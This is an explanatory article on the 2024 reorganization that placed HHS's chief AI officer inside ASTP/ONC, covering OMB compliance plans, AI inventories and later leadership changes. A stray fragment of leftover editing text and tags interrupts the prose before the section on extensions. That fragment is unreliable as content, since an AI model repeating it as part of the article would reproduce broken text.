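# The 2024 HHS reorganization that made ONC the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy

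## Who handled AI at HHS before July 2024

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs Medicare, regulates medicines and pays for much of the country's medical research. One of its smaller offices, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets policy and standards for electronic health records. In July 2024 HHS gave the head of ONC a second title, Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, renamed the office ASTP/ONC, and moved the department's chief technology, data and AI officers into it. On March 31, 2026, HHS announced that it was reversing the change.

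The chief AI officer (CAIO) coordinates the department's AI policy and its own use of AI. The job involved little before 2024, and any judgment about whether the CAIO's office mattered to the oversight of AI across HHS has to start from that fact.

### A department of divisions

HHS is a group of agencies and offices, which it calls Divisions, under a shared Secretary. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund and carry out research, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) work on public health, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) run the large insurance programs. Each of these big agencies has its own leadership and technical staff and largely runs itself. The Secretary and Deputy Secretary also have staff offices, which make policy and provide services for the whole department.

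Micky Tripathi, who led ONC from 2021 and later took on the AI job as well, said that "most of the real horsepower" came from the Divisions in an October 2024 interview with Washington Technology, *Inside the HHS reorganization to prioritize AI and emerging tech*. An AI official at department level could look for gaps and duplicated projects or write common rules, but the AI systems and most of the people who understood them were in the Divisions.

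ONC is a staff office, but unusually, its main powers apply outside the department. President George W. Bush created it by executive order in 2004, when most medical records were still on paper. In a July 2024 post for ONC, Tripathi recalled that the first National Coordinator, David Brailer, had about $52 million for the whole country, roughly the budget of a single project in Massachusetts at the time. Congress wrote the office into law in 2009, as part of an economic stimulus act that also created an incentive program, eventually worth $35 billion, to get doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records.

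ONC influences the market through certification. It publishes criteria for health records software, such as the format for passing data between systems, and developers submit their products to be tested against them. The program is voluntary, but developers have a strong reason to join. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out that hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. By Tripathi's figures, 97% of hospitals and 80% of physician offices were using certified products in 2024. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gave ONC further work on "information blocking", practices that obstruct the exchange of health records.

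The chief information officer (CIO) runs HHS's own IT and its security. In 2024 the CIO's office (OCIO) was part of the office of the Assistant Secretary for Administration (ASA), who looks after internal management. Karl Mathias, who took over in March 2022, was the eighth CIO in seven years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS taps new CIO as AI chief departs*.

According to ONC's *HHS reorg seeks to streamline tech, cyber policy*, three offices had traditionally determined the department's approach to technology and data: ONC, the ASA, and the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which deals with public health emergencies. HHS had also had a chief technology officer (CTO), but that post had been empty since 2020. Tripathi wrote that ONC had come to play an "informal role" in technology and data policy across the department.

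### Two kinds of AI oversight

"AI oversight" at HHS can mean two different jobs. One is controlling the department's own use of AI, such as deciding whether CMS staff may rely on a model to sort claims and what checks they must run first. The other is regulating AI that hospitals, software companies and device makers build or use. The two jobs involve different legal powers and mostly different officials.

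The boundary appears in M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), covers AI that agencies develop, use or buy, but not their regulation of other people's AI. According to a footnote, it does not apply to an AI tool that an agency examines to find out whether the tool breaks the law, but it does apply if the agency then uses the same tool to investigate someone else. The memorandum also excludes AI for basic and applied research, unless the research aims at an application for the agency itself. This exclusion matters at HHS because the department includes NIH.

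A chief AI officer's powers under M-24-10 covered only the department's own systems. Outside those systems, FDA regulates AI software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. In January 2021, it was already preparing a framework for changes to such software, according to Nextgov's *HHS Makes Strategic Moves to Achieve Ultimate ‘Artificial Intelligence Ambition’*.

ONC became involved in AI through its certification of health records software. Its rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), usually called HTI-1, required developers of certified records software to give users information about the design, training and evaluation of predictive tools in it, such as a sepsis alert, and to apply risk management to the tools they supplied. The rule covered only certified products, and developers had until the end of 2024 to comply, according to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes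 significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023). Nonalgorithmic reported that ONC finalized the removal of both requirements in October 2026.

FDA and ONC got their authority for this work from Congress, so they did not need a CAIO to do it.

### The CAIO in the CIO's office

HHS had a chief AI officer (CAIO) well before the White House required one. Executive Order 13960, which President Donald Trump signed in December 2020, required federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year and check existing systems against a set of principles for trustworthy AI. Around the turn of 2021, the chief information officer (CIO), Perryn Ashmore, gave this work to Oki Mek, a senior adviser who had also been chief technology officer in the department's acquisition division. Nextgov's *HHS Names First Ever Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer* quotes Ashmore describing Mek as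 CAIO "for the Office of the Chief Information Officer". Mek's duties covered the whole department, but the post belonged to the CIO, who had created and filled it.

Later that January HHS adopted a seven-page AI strategy, which OCIO and the Secretary's immediate office had drafted after discussions going back to 2019. It gave HHS four roles in AI, as regulator, investor, convener and catalyst, which covered both kinds of oversight. It also set up an AI Council with members from across the Divisions, which Mek was to co-chair with a senior official who reported directly to the Secretary. The other chair's access to the Secretary partly made up for Mek's lack of it as CAIO.

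Nextgov listed four areas of work for the council: training the workforce, encouraging research and innovation in health AI, spreading basic AI tools through the department, and promoting ethical and trustworthy use. Most of this work concerned getting more AI built and used rather than overseeing it. But Mek's office also planned a standard framework for trustworthy AI, pilot projects, and a community of practice for staff.

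Mek left on February 26, 2022, after about a year as CAIO. Greg Singleton took over in March and held the post for a little over two years.

### What the White House demanded in 2023 and 2024

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, required agencies to have a chief AI officer (CAIO), a position that had been optional. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave the details in memorandum M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, which it replaced in April 2025. M-24-10 treated each executive department as one agency, so HHS needed a single CAIO responsible for AI in all its Divisions and had 60 days to name one. An agency that already had a CAIO was to consider whether to give that person more authority or appoint somebody else.

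The memorandum required the CAIO of a large department to hold a post at the "Senior Executive Service, Scientific and Professional, or Senior Leader level, or equivalent". The Senior Executive Service is the government's corps of top managers, while the other two categories are for senior specialists whose main work is not management, so a highly ranked technical expert would have qualified. This is a little looser than "executive level", the phrase officials and reporters have tended to use for the requirement. Young also required the CAIO to rank high enough to deal regularly with the agency's leadership, including the Deputy Secretary.

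Those terms required HHS to raise the rank of the post but not to move it out of the CIO's office. Young expressly allowed agencies to give the job to an existing CIO, chief data officer or CTO with significant expertise in AI, and many did.

The memorandum also required a governance board, with the Deputy Secretary as chair and the CAIO as vice-chair. The full board had to meet at least twice a year and include senior officials responsible for IT, privacy, civil rights, budget, legal matters and several other fields. This arrangement was firmer than the 2021 council because it guaranteed the CAIO a seat on a board chaired by the department's second-ranking official.

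Each agency had to keep publishing a yearly inventory of its AI uses. Starting in 2024, the inventory had to identify "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" uses, broadly those where the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action affecting people's safety or rights. The agency had to follow a set of minimum practices for those uses by December 1, 2024, or stop using the AI. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year.

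Before using such a system, staff had to write an impact assessment covering its purpose, its risks and the quality of its data. They had to test it in realistic conditions, then have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. Once the system was running, they had to monitor it, repeat the human review at least once a year, and train its operators. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to, among other things, check for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and consult the affected communities.

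A CAIO could loosen these rules as well as enforce them. The memorandum listed purposes for which AI counted as safety-impacting or rights-impacting by default, but a CAIO could decide, based on a written risk assessment, that a particular system was neither. A CAIO could also waive a minimum practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The CAIO had to report both kinds of decision to OMB within 30 days and could not delegate them. These powers were the closest M-24-10 came to giving one person control over the Divisions' AI, and they are the best reason to care who held the post and whom that person answered to.

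### An acting chief and a staff of three

The 60 days ended on May 27, 2024. HHS's website still listed Singleton as CAIO on May 14. By about the end of the month it listed Tripathi as acting CAIO, according to Alder's *HHS names acting chief AI officer as it searches for permanent official*. A spokesperson told Alder that Singleton remained in the department's IT workforce and noted that OMB wanted CAIOs at executive level. This suggests that Singleton did not rank high enough, though the spokesperson did not say so. Tripathi was already co-chair of the department's AI Task Force, and he stayed on as head of ONC.

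About two months before HHS reorganized, Tripathi became responsible for both kinds of oversight. The office he led had just written transparency rules for algorithms from outside the department, and he was now also accountable for the department's own algorithms. The small AI office that supported the CAIO was still in the CIO's organization.

Tripathi told Washington Technology that only three people at department level had worked on AI before the move. The chief data officer's office had fewer than ten. ONC had about 180, so the incoming AI and data staff would add about a dozen at most. These figures exclude everyone who worked on AI inside FDA, NIH, CDC and CMS, and under M-24-10, the CAIO's staff were not expected to do all the testing and reviewing themselves. But an inventory for the whole department, a compliance plan, a new board and a December deadline were a lot for three people,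 and Tripathi said, "We had too few resources already."

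## What the July 2024 reorganization changed, and why

HHS announced the reorganization on July 25, 2024, and it took effect immediately, according to GovCIO's *HHS Aligns AI, Tech Strategy Under its Policy Agency*. HHS formalized the change in a two-page notice signed by Xavier Becerra, then the Secretary, and published on July 29 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (89 FR 60903). The notice replaced the list of ONC's offices and functions in HHS's statement of organization with a new one.

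### The new chart

The notice gave ONC's head the added title of Assistant Secretary and moved technology and data policy from the Assistant Secretary for Administration to ONC. ONC already had offices for policy, for standards and certification, and for its own operations. The reorganization added an Office of the Chief Technology Officer, which contained the offices of the chief AI officer and the chief data officer.

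On paper, the reorganization left two officials between the Chief AI Officer (CAIO) and the Secretary, the same number as before. The CAIO's office had been part of the Chief Information Officer's, which was part of the Assistant Secretary for Administration's. After the move, the CAIO would report to the Chief Technology Officer (CTO), and the CTO to the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, who as National Coordinator reports directly to the Secretary by law. The notice made the CTO a career member of the Senior Executive Service, with the title Associate Deputy Assistant Secretary, but set no rank for the CAIO.

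At first, Micky Tripathi was both Assistant Secretary and acting Chief AI Officer (CAIO), and the Chief Technology Officer post between the two was vacant. "I guess I report to myself," he told Nextgov/FCW in an interview that Washington Technology carried. Once HHS hired a permanent CAIO, that person would be two levels below the Assistant Secretary. OMB's memorandum M-24-10 also gave the CAIO access to the Deputy Secretary, who had to chair the department's AI governance board, but the CAIO would have had that access wherever HHS put the job.

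The notice lists six functions for the CTO's office:

1. carrying out the 21st Century Cures Act and the HITECH Act, the health IT part of the 2009 stimulus law
2. setting digital strategy for the whole department and supplying teams to work on digital projects in its programs
3. running data policy across HHS, including stewardship, privacy and security
4. anticipating needs in technology and data policy, so that HHS can respond early to changes in industry
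5. providing strategic leadership on "novel technologies", including ethical, legal and social matters, to health and human services initiatives and to industry
6. encouraging experimentation, research and the adoption of new technology in HHS programs

AI does not appear in any of the six functions. The notice uses the term only in the title of the CAIO's office, for which it lists no separate functions. The fifth function comes closest, since AI is presumably a novel technology, but it concerns leadership and advice. None of the functions covers the AI use case inventory, risk assessments or waivers. The omission matters less because the CAIO's strongest powers came from M-24-10 and were attached to the post, but the notice did not add to those powers.

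### The jobs as HHS described them

The press release was more specific about AI. Medical Laboratory Observer's *HHS reorganizes technology, cybersecurity, data, and artificial intelligence strategy and policy functions* (2024), which reproduces most of the release, lists five duties for the CAIO: setting the department's AI policy and strategy; establishing governance, policies and "risk management approaches" for HHS's internal uses of AI; coordinating the department's approach to AI in the health and human services sectors; supporting safe and appropriate use of AI across HHS; and coordinating hiring and training.

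The second duty most resembles oversight and covers roughly the same ground as M-24-10. The third extends outside the department, but the CAIO's role is only to coordinate. For example, a CAIO could try to get FDA and CMS to take compatible positions on an AI tool that hospitals use, but the two agencies would still make the decisions.

The recruitment drive emphasized a different part of the CAIO's job. Steven Posnack, ONC's deputy national coordinator, advertised the three positions on LinkedIn, and ONC held a webinar for applicants on August 1. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS hiring senior leaders to lead health tech, data and AI strategies* reported that Posnack wanted a CAIO to advance AI "in healthcare while ensuring ethical and equitable AI use", a CTO to "drive innovation and transformation within HHS", and a CDO to look after data operations. An applicant who read only the LinkedIn post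 might have expected the CAIO to focus mostly on hospitals and software companies, but the binding duties concerned the department's own systems.

The CDO's job changed least. According to the press release, the CDO would "continue" to oversee data governance and policy, manage the HHS data strategy and help the Divisions share data. FedScoop's *Health and Human Services announces tech, data, AI, and cyber reorganization* reported that Mahnaz Dean was acting CDO, so HHS was looking to fill all three posts permanently.

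The CTO's office was also to include an Office of Digital Services, which HHS named in the press release but not in the notice. ONC already helped the Divisions apply health IT standards in their regulations and contracts, and the new office would extend that help to data strategy and new uses of AI. Tripathi described teams "on demand" in GovCIO's *Micky Tripathi* (2024), so that Divisions would not have to hire the expertise themselves. This would have been most useful to the smaller Divisions, since NIH or CMS had far more technical staff than ONC did. It might also have let the CAIO learn of AI projects early, because Divisions would have had a reason to ask for help.

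### The cybersecurity program went elsewhere

The reorganization also moved the 405(d) Program from the ASA to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), a change that did not involve ONC. The program, named for a section of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, brings HHS together with an industry council to agree on security practices for health care organizations. ASPR already handled the department's other work on the health sector's cybersecurity.

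The press release is clear that the cybersecurity program went to ASPR, and FedScoop still placed it there in its report on the 2026 reversal. Some other later coverage gets this wrong. Federal News Network's *HHS CIO regains authority in latest reorganization* (2026) says the program went to ONC, and HIT Consultant (2026) lists "specific cybersecurity functions" among those HHS later took back from ONC. The confusion may go back to the first week or two, when the law firm DLA Piper titled its client alert *HHS stands up new office for artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, and health technology* (2024).

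Tripathi told Federal News Network in August 2024 that the reorganization put cybersecurity under ASPR, enterprise IT under the CIO, and the strategic use of technology, data and AI under ASTP/ONC. This slightly oversimplifies cybersecurity. The CIO remained responsible for the security of HHS's own systems, while ASPR helped hospitals and other outside organizations with theirs.

### Why HHS did it

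Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm said the reorganization built on the health IT work ONC already did with both the Divisions and industry, in a statement that appears in Digital Health Insights' *HHS reshuffle gives ONC major new powers in the AI ecosystem* (2024). Becerra's official statement explains less. He said that cybersecurity, data and AI were among "the most pressing issues facing the health care space" and that HHS had to be "agile, accountable, and strategic", but all of that could be true with the CAIO in the CIO's office.

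Tripathi made the detailed case for the reorganization, mostly in interviews. He said that HHS had taken on a data strategy, a cybersecurity strategy and then AI since 2021, and that each time staff from ONC and the offices of the Secretary and Deputy Secretary had put together a temporary team. "We didn't drop any balls," he told Federal News Network, but he did not think the department could keep working that way.

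He also said that preparations had taken about 12 months, with Palm's office helping to lead them. They therefore began around the summer of 2023, some months before President Biden's executive order required a CAIO. So the order can hardly have been the original reason for the reorganization, though it created much of the new office's first work.

Tripathi made a second argument, about the CIO, in FedScoop's *Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS’s new technology-focused assistant secretary*. He called the CIO's internal compliance work a "huge job in itself" and said AI and data strategy also had a side that was "really more externally focused". ONC had experience with that side, having spent years getting software developers and hospitals to use common data standards and persuading CMS and CDC to build their quality measures and public health reporting on them. Tripathi called this a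 "chassis" to which HHS could add other kinds of technology strategy.

This is a good argument for giving ONC the department's AI policy for the health sector. It is less convincing for the CAIO's duties under M-24-10, which were largely compliance work on AI that HHS itself used. Tripathi did tell FedScoop that compliance with the memorandum would be among his first concerns once he had filled the three posts. GovCIO's *HHS Reorganization Focuses on More Strategic Thinking About AI, Tech and Data* also reports him saying that the consolidation would put more emphasis on internal uses of AI, and describes the new position as a "single point of accountability". But if the internal work was so important, it is not obvious why HHS gave it to an outward-looking office.

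A department-level AI office probably spends much of its time getting large agencies to agree, whatever the policy. Tripathi gave GovCIO the example of generative AI in peer review, where outside experts judge research proposals. If NIH had a policy on whether reviewers could use it, he wanted that policy to be consistent across HHS. Writing such a rule takes knowledge of the technology and the patience to get several agencies to agree on one text, which ONC had long been doing with data standards. Tripathi also hoped that clear rules would get more staff to use AI, since some might "shy away" from it for fear of breaking rules they did not understand.

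Tripathi also argued that technology had become a core function of HHS, and that the department should plan for it as one and stop treating it as an administrative cost to minimize. This supported moving technology policy out of the ASA's office, which handled internal administration, but did not particularly favor moving it to ONC.

Finally, he wanted the CTO post to outlast whoever held it. He told FedScoop that the job had been "personality-driven" and had varied in importance from one administration to the next. The new office would have a written mission that did not depend on the person in charge. This was an improvement, since the CTO job had lapsed when Ed Simcox left in 2020. But any later Secretary could change the mission by signing another notice.

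### Pilot first, then hand over

The CIO would still be essential to AI at HHS, because ASTP/ONC did not run the department's computers. Tripathi planned for the CTO's office to set the strategy, try out new tools and decide which were worth having across the department. The CIO would then make them available, "on every person's laptop, for example".

The plan separated the choice of a tool from its operation, which helps oversight because the people who test a system are not the ones under pressure to get it running. But by the time M-24-10's rules on monitoring and yearly review applied to a system, the CIO would be running it, while the CAIO, who had to answer to OMB for it, would be in a different office. Tripathi did not tell FedScoop who would do the monitoring. The handoff also applied only to tools for the whole department, so a model that CDC built for its own use would not necessarily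 pass through either office.

### What the notice left alone

The notice changed HHS's internal organization but gave ASTP/ONC no new power to regulate the health sector or overrule the Divisions. Its last clause kept existing delegations of authority in force, so officials in the offices that moved kept their powers.

The reorganization did not change FDA's position. According to DLA Piper's alert, the agency's device center would keep its authority over AI-enabled medical devices and would coordinate with the CAIO. ONC's authority over AI still came from certifying health records software. For the Divisions' internal use of AI, Tripathi told Nextgov/FCW that he wanted guidance that "sets up some guardrails" without stifling them. This was a realistic aim because his office depended largely on their cooperation.

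The reorganization also brought no new money. The press release mentioned "new staff and funding transitioning into the division", but these came from the ASA. An ASTP spokesperson confirmed to Fierce Healthcare that the change was budget neutral (*HHS' health IT office makeover may tip the scales in historic funding*). Apart from two temporary increases, ONC's appropriation had stayed between $50 million and $65 million since its creation, although recent presidential budget requests had exceeded $100 million. In September, Tripathi told GovCIO that AI had been "already an underfunded activity" and that consolidation would help, but that he needed more resources.

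### How people read it at the time

The reorganization came with no new laws or budget, but many early readers saw a bigger change than the notice contained. A Digital Health Insights headline described "major new powers" for ONC. STAT News' *Federal regulation of health data and AI expected to get a boost* reported that the industry was eager to influence whatever rules came next. A boost was possible, since a better-staffed office might write more rules under the laws it already had.

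People closer to ONC tended to be more measured. Tom Leary of HIMSS, a health IT association, told Fierce Healthcare that the change formalized work Tripathi's team had been doing for about 18 months. The one real gain he expected was that a CAIO under an assistant secretary could consider AI strategy for all of HHS rather than only health IT. Jason Johnson, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, thought HHS was partly trying to fill a gap that Congress had left in the law on AI and cybersecurity. Probably the most accurate account was a legal commentary on Mondaq, which described ONC's position inside HHS as "elevated" but noted that the department had so far regulated AI only tool by tool, under the narrow authority of individual agencies.

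Another theory was that the government was taking AI governance back from industry. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a private group of health systems, technology companies and others that has worked on voluntary standards for AI in health care since 2021. Tripathi and Troy Tazbaz, who ran FDA's digital health center, were non-voting members of its board until both left in early July 2024. Wicklund (2024), in *HHS Reorganizes ONC to Highlight AI, Cybersecurity Governance*, concluded from the departures and the reorganization that the government might be distancing itself from collaboration with industry.

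Although the timing is suggestive, Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare that he left because, as CAIO and co-chair of the AI task force, he now worked formally with every agency in the department, which could create conflicts of interest. He said leaving was "not a reflection at all on CHAI". His explanation fits the dates, since he had become acting CAIO in May, but it does not explain why Tazbaz, who had no such role, also left. FDA said only that it no longer needed to take part at board level. Politics may have contributed. On June 18, Republican lawmakers had written to FDA to warn against "outsourcing" its work to groups like CHAI, and Healthcare Dive noted that the resignations came shortly afterward.

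The reorganization was not a takeover of CHAI's work. HHS had been planning the change for about a year, and it gave ASTP/ONC no power to set standards for the AI that hospitals buy, apart from the certified software ONC already covered.

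## AI oversight under ASTP/ONC, July 2024 to March 2026

The July 2024 notice placed the chief AI officer's office (OCAIO) in ASTP/ONC but gave it no duties of its own. Two months later, OCAIO wrote the plan that M-24-10 required of agencies using AI. That plan, HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), made OCAIO responsible for carrying out the memorandum across the department.

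### The 2024 compliance plan

Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm and Micky Tripathi, the acting CAIO, led the AI Governance Board that M-24-10 required. The board first met in May 2024, two months before the reorganization. OCAIO planned a second meeting for late fall.

The Divisions did most of the daily work. OCAIO required each of them to name a Senior Liaison for AI to act as its single contact and help compile the inventory. This was probably the only workable arrangement for such a small office. OCAIO was also checking the Divisions' own AI policies against M-24-10 and starting a community of practice for staff, much like the one Oki Mek's office had planned in 2021.

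The main safeguard was M-24-10's December 1, 2024, deadline, which OCAIO applied to every Division. OCAIO would help Divisions find their safety-impacting and rights-impacting systems and work out which minimum practices were missing. It might also ask outside vendors for better documentation or more testing, though vendors could refuse.

OCAIO had not yet written a procedure for waivers. It planned to do so during fiscal year 2025, which began on October 1, along with a fuller guide to the minimum practices that would draw on the first year's experience. The Divisions therefore had to meet the deadline largely without detailed instructions.

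The plan also depended on the CIO. OCAIO wanted to review AI through existing HHS processes such as the "authority to operate", a formal approval, based mainly on security, that a federal system needs before it goes into service. Refusing that approval keeps a system out of service, which a liaison has no power to do. In this respect the move probably made oversight harder, because it put the people writing the AI rules in a different office from the people with the most practical means of enforcing them.

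### Four flagged uses out of 271

HHS's 2024 inventory, published on December 16, listed 271 uses of AI, up from 163 a year earlier. Of these, 104 were in regular operation, 35 were being implemented, 116 were at an earlier stage, and 16 had been retired.

Only four of the 271 AI uses were safety-impacting or rights-impacting, according to FedScoop's *HHS reports 66% increase in AI uses as agencies release inventories*. The Health Resources and Services Administration, which supports the health workforce, had two rights-impacting tools for reviewing applications to its programs. The Administration for Children and Families had two safety-impacting tools, one for records of family separations and one for reports about children who had left the government's care.

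Other large departments flagged far more of their AI uses. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) shows that Veterans Affairs flagged 145 of its 229 uses, Justice 124 of 240 and Homeland Security 34 of 183. The share was about 16% across the government and 1.5% at HHS.

Differences in the agencies' work explain part of the gap. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and Justice enforces the law, while HHS mostly funds research, pays for care and regulates products, and the inventory leaves out most research. But all four of the flagged tools at HHS were still in planning or development. HHS had therefore decided that none of its 104 systems in regular operation was a principal basis for decisions affecting people's safety or rights, so the December 1 deadline could not force it to shut any system down.

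source title, if any, and none was added.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
That probably also explains why extensions mattered little at HHS. An extension is only useful for a system that is already running, so HHS would have had little reason to ask for any. According to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), OMB had granted extensions for 206 of the 227 flagged uses that agencies had reported by December 16. The council does not break down the 206 by agency.

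### The family-separation tool

One of the four flagged tools shows how much of this system the public could see. ACF's Office of Refugee Resettlement cares for children who are in the country without a parent or guardian, including some whom immigration officers have separated from their families. The settlement in *Ms. L. v. ICE* requires Customs and Border Protection to send the office certain facts about the parent and the reason for the separation. This information arrives as free text, sometimes with required facts missing, and staff had been tracking it by hand.

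ACF began work on an AI tool for this in August 2024. According to the tool's entry in HHS's inventory, *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, commercial language models read the text, pick out the facts that the settlement requires and highlight any that are missing. The office's intake team then does a final review and asks Customs and Border Protection for anything still missing. A contractor was building the tool on ACF's version of Foundry, Palantir's data platform.

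The entry completes the first step, listing the tool, and shows the result of the second by classifying it as safety-impacting. It does not explain the classification, but the likely reason is that the data would "assist in the placement process", meaning decisions about where a child goes to live.

The third step was to apply the minimum practices. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to answer extra questions about how each flagged use met them. HHS's page for the tool has none of these answers. The tool's early stage may explain this, because OMB noted that many of its questions applied only later in development. Still, agencies across the government had by then completed impact assessments for more than 80% of flagged uses, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*.

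According to the page, the system had its authority to operate, but its privacy assessment was "ongoing" and the documentation of its data was only partly complete. ACF also answered "N/A" when asked whether the tool involved personally identifiable information, even though the software adds facts about parents to a child's profile.

The page also shows no waiver, extension or shutdown, none of which ACF needed while the tool was in development. Before putting it into service, ACF would have had to complete the minimum practices or obtain a waiver, but the entry has no date for that. The page therefore shows that HHS considered the tool risky, but not what anyone had done about the risk.

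### A strategic plan and three new officials

OCAIO's other large task was to help carry out a department-wide AI strategy, which HHS released on January 10, 2025, ten days before the change of administration. A steering committee, several working groups and the department's AI Task Force wrote it, so it was not OCAIO's work alone. HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2025) has four goals: encouraging innovation and adoption, promoting trustworthy development and responsible use, widening access to AI, and preparing the workforce. It applies them to five main domains: medical research, medical products, healthcare delivery, human services and public health. Two more chapters cover cybersecurity and the department's internal operations.

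The American Hospital Association told its members that the plan had no immediate regulatory impact. The plan includes a disclaimer that it does not change or interpret any requirement under the main food, drug and public health laws.

The chapter on internal operations matters most for oversight because it settled who would monitor an AI system once the CIO was running it, which Tripathi had left open in 2024. OCAIO would set up monitoring for systems used across the department and issue guidelines for Divisions to monitor their own. The CIO's office would check security. OCAIO would also develop common ways of buying AI and help create "sandboxes", closed environments in which staff could test a tool before wider release. This division of work was sensible, but nearly all of it was still only planned.

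The officials who were to carry it out had only just arrived. On January 13, HHS posted biographies of Alicia Rouault as chief technology officer, Meghan Dierks as chief AI officer and Kristen Honey as chief data officer. According to FedScoop's *HHS names three officials to lead AI, technology and data portfolios*, Dierks had started on December 30 and the other two started that day. Rouault came from the White House's US Digital Service, and Honey had helped set up the department's data office in 2020. Dierks had been chief data officer at Komodo Health, a healthcare software company, and had worked at FDA's device center from 2006 to 2009.

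A full-time CAIO from industry was rare in the federal government. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) looked at 266 agencies and found that 80 had publicly named a CAIO by October 20, 2024. Of those officials, 89% already had another major job, most often CIO (29%) or chief data officer (15%). Only one agency had brought in someone from outside government.

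On the study's cutoff date, HHS was fairly typical because Tripathi held the AI role while also running ONC. It became an exception when it hired Dierks solely as CAIO, which gave it a chance to see what a CAIO could do without a second job. Wang and colleagues questioned whether officials with two jobs could give AI governance enough priority.

HHS's other arrangements were less unusual. All 24 of the large agencies in the study published compliance plans, 19 of them on time. Only about a third of agencies specifically requested money for AI in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, those agencies requested an average of $270,000 for the CAIO's staff and operations. OCAIO was therefore not alone in having broad responsibilities and little funding.

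### The CIO takes the AI job again

President Trump took office a week after HHS announced the appointments and revoked President Biden's AI order the same day. Palm and Tripathi left with the old administration. On April 1, HHS began layoffs that eventually removed thousands of employees. Two days later, OMB issued M-25-21 to replace M-24-10, the rules the new officials had joined HHS to carry out.

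Rouault and Dierks both left in 2025. Zachary Terrell became CTO, and Clark Minor, the CIO, became acting CAIO. Minor was in that role by September 30, when he issued the department's next compliance plan, so Dierks was CAIO for at most nine months. That was too short to show whether a full-time CAIO in ASTP/ONC would have made a difference.

OCAIO was still formally part of ASTP/ONC, but the official in charge of the department's IT now also held its top AI job. This was the most common arrangement in the Stanford study, and HHS had returned to it about six months before announcing a change to the organization chart.

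M-25-21 merged the safety-impacting and rights-impacting classes of AI into a single "high-impact" class, but kept the "principal basis" test and much of the earlier list of minimum practices. Where appropriate, agencies also had to offer people affected by a decision human review and a chance to appeal. OMB justified these practices as a way to keep faster innovation from coming "at the expense of the American people".

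### The two compliance plans compared

HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) closely resembles its predecessor, and some passages on the inventory and training are almost the same.

| | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who led the work | OCAIO, inside ASTP/ONC | Clark Minor, as acting CAIO |
| Board | Deputy Secretary as chair, acting CAIO as co-chair | Deputy Secretary as chair, at least two meetings a year |
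| Link to the Divisions | One Senior Liaison for AI in each | A group of senior leaders from the Divisions |
| Inventory | Plans for standard categories and written procedures | Plans for the same, plus metrics for judging high-impact uses |
| Waivers | OCAIO decides; written procedure due in fiscal 2025 | Acting CAIO decides; work on the procedure continues through fiscal 2026 |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024, or stop | April 3, 2026, or stop |

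Formally, the board was as important as before. Jim O'Neill, the new Deputy Secretary, led it, and it was to oversee "all major decisions related to AI". The 2025 plan does not describe the CAIO as the board's co-chair, but it calls for the two to work together.

OCAIO had promised the waiver procedure for fiscal 2025, but it was still unfinished when HHS issued the second plan on the last day of that fiscal year. The standard categories for the inventory were also still to come. The delay is understandable, since OMB had changed the rules halfway through the year and the department had lost its CAIO and many other staff. As a result, AI oversight under ASTP/ONC produced a good deal of planning but few finished procedures.

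The clearest change was that policy writing moved from OCAIO to the CIO's office. In 2024, OCAIO was reviewing AI policies from across HHS. A year later, the CIO's office was reviewing and consolidating the department's IT policies, partly to add guidance on AI and to remove "burdensome and unmandated directives". ASTP/ONC does not appear in the 2025 plan.

The second plan also put more weight on granting AI products authority to operate quickly, but HHS relied on the same process to make sure that systems kept following the risk rules. With the CIO as acting CAIO, one person now had a strong interest in both speed and compliance. Combining the roles removed an awkward handoff between two offices, but it also weakened the separation between the people choosing and running AI and the people checking it.

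### More AI and fewer flagged uses

HHS published a new AI strategy on December 4, 2025. *HHS Releases Strategy Positioning Artificial Intelligence as the Core of Health Innovation* (Crossan, 2025) describes a 21-page document that followed from President Trump's AI orders and M-25-21. Minor's compliance plan had already called the strategy "recently released" in September, so staff may have seen it before the public.

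HHS listed governance and risk management first among the strategy's five pillars. The others were shared infrastructure, workforce development, research, and the modernization of care and public health. The January plan focused on the whole health sector, while this strategy gave more attention to the department's own staff. HHS called its aim of getting the Divisions to work together on technology "OneHHS." It credited the CIO with helping to give everyone in the department access to ChatGPT.

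HHS's inventory listed 447 AI uses for 2025, the most of any agency, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop reported in *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* that this was a 65% rise, although more than half of the uses were still in pilots or earlier stages. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that neither the compliance plan nor the strategy made clear that HHS had prepared for such growth.

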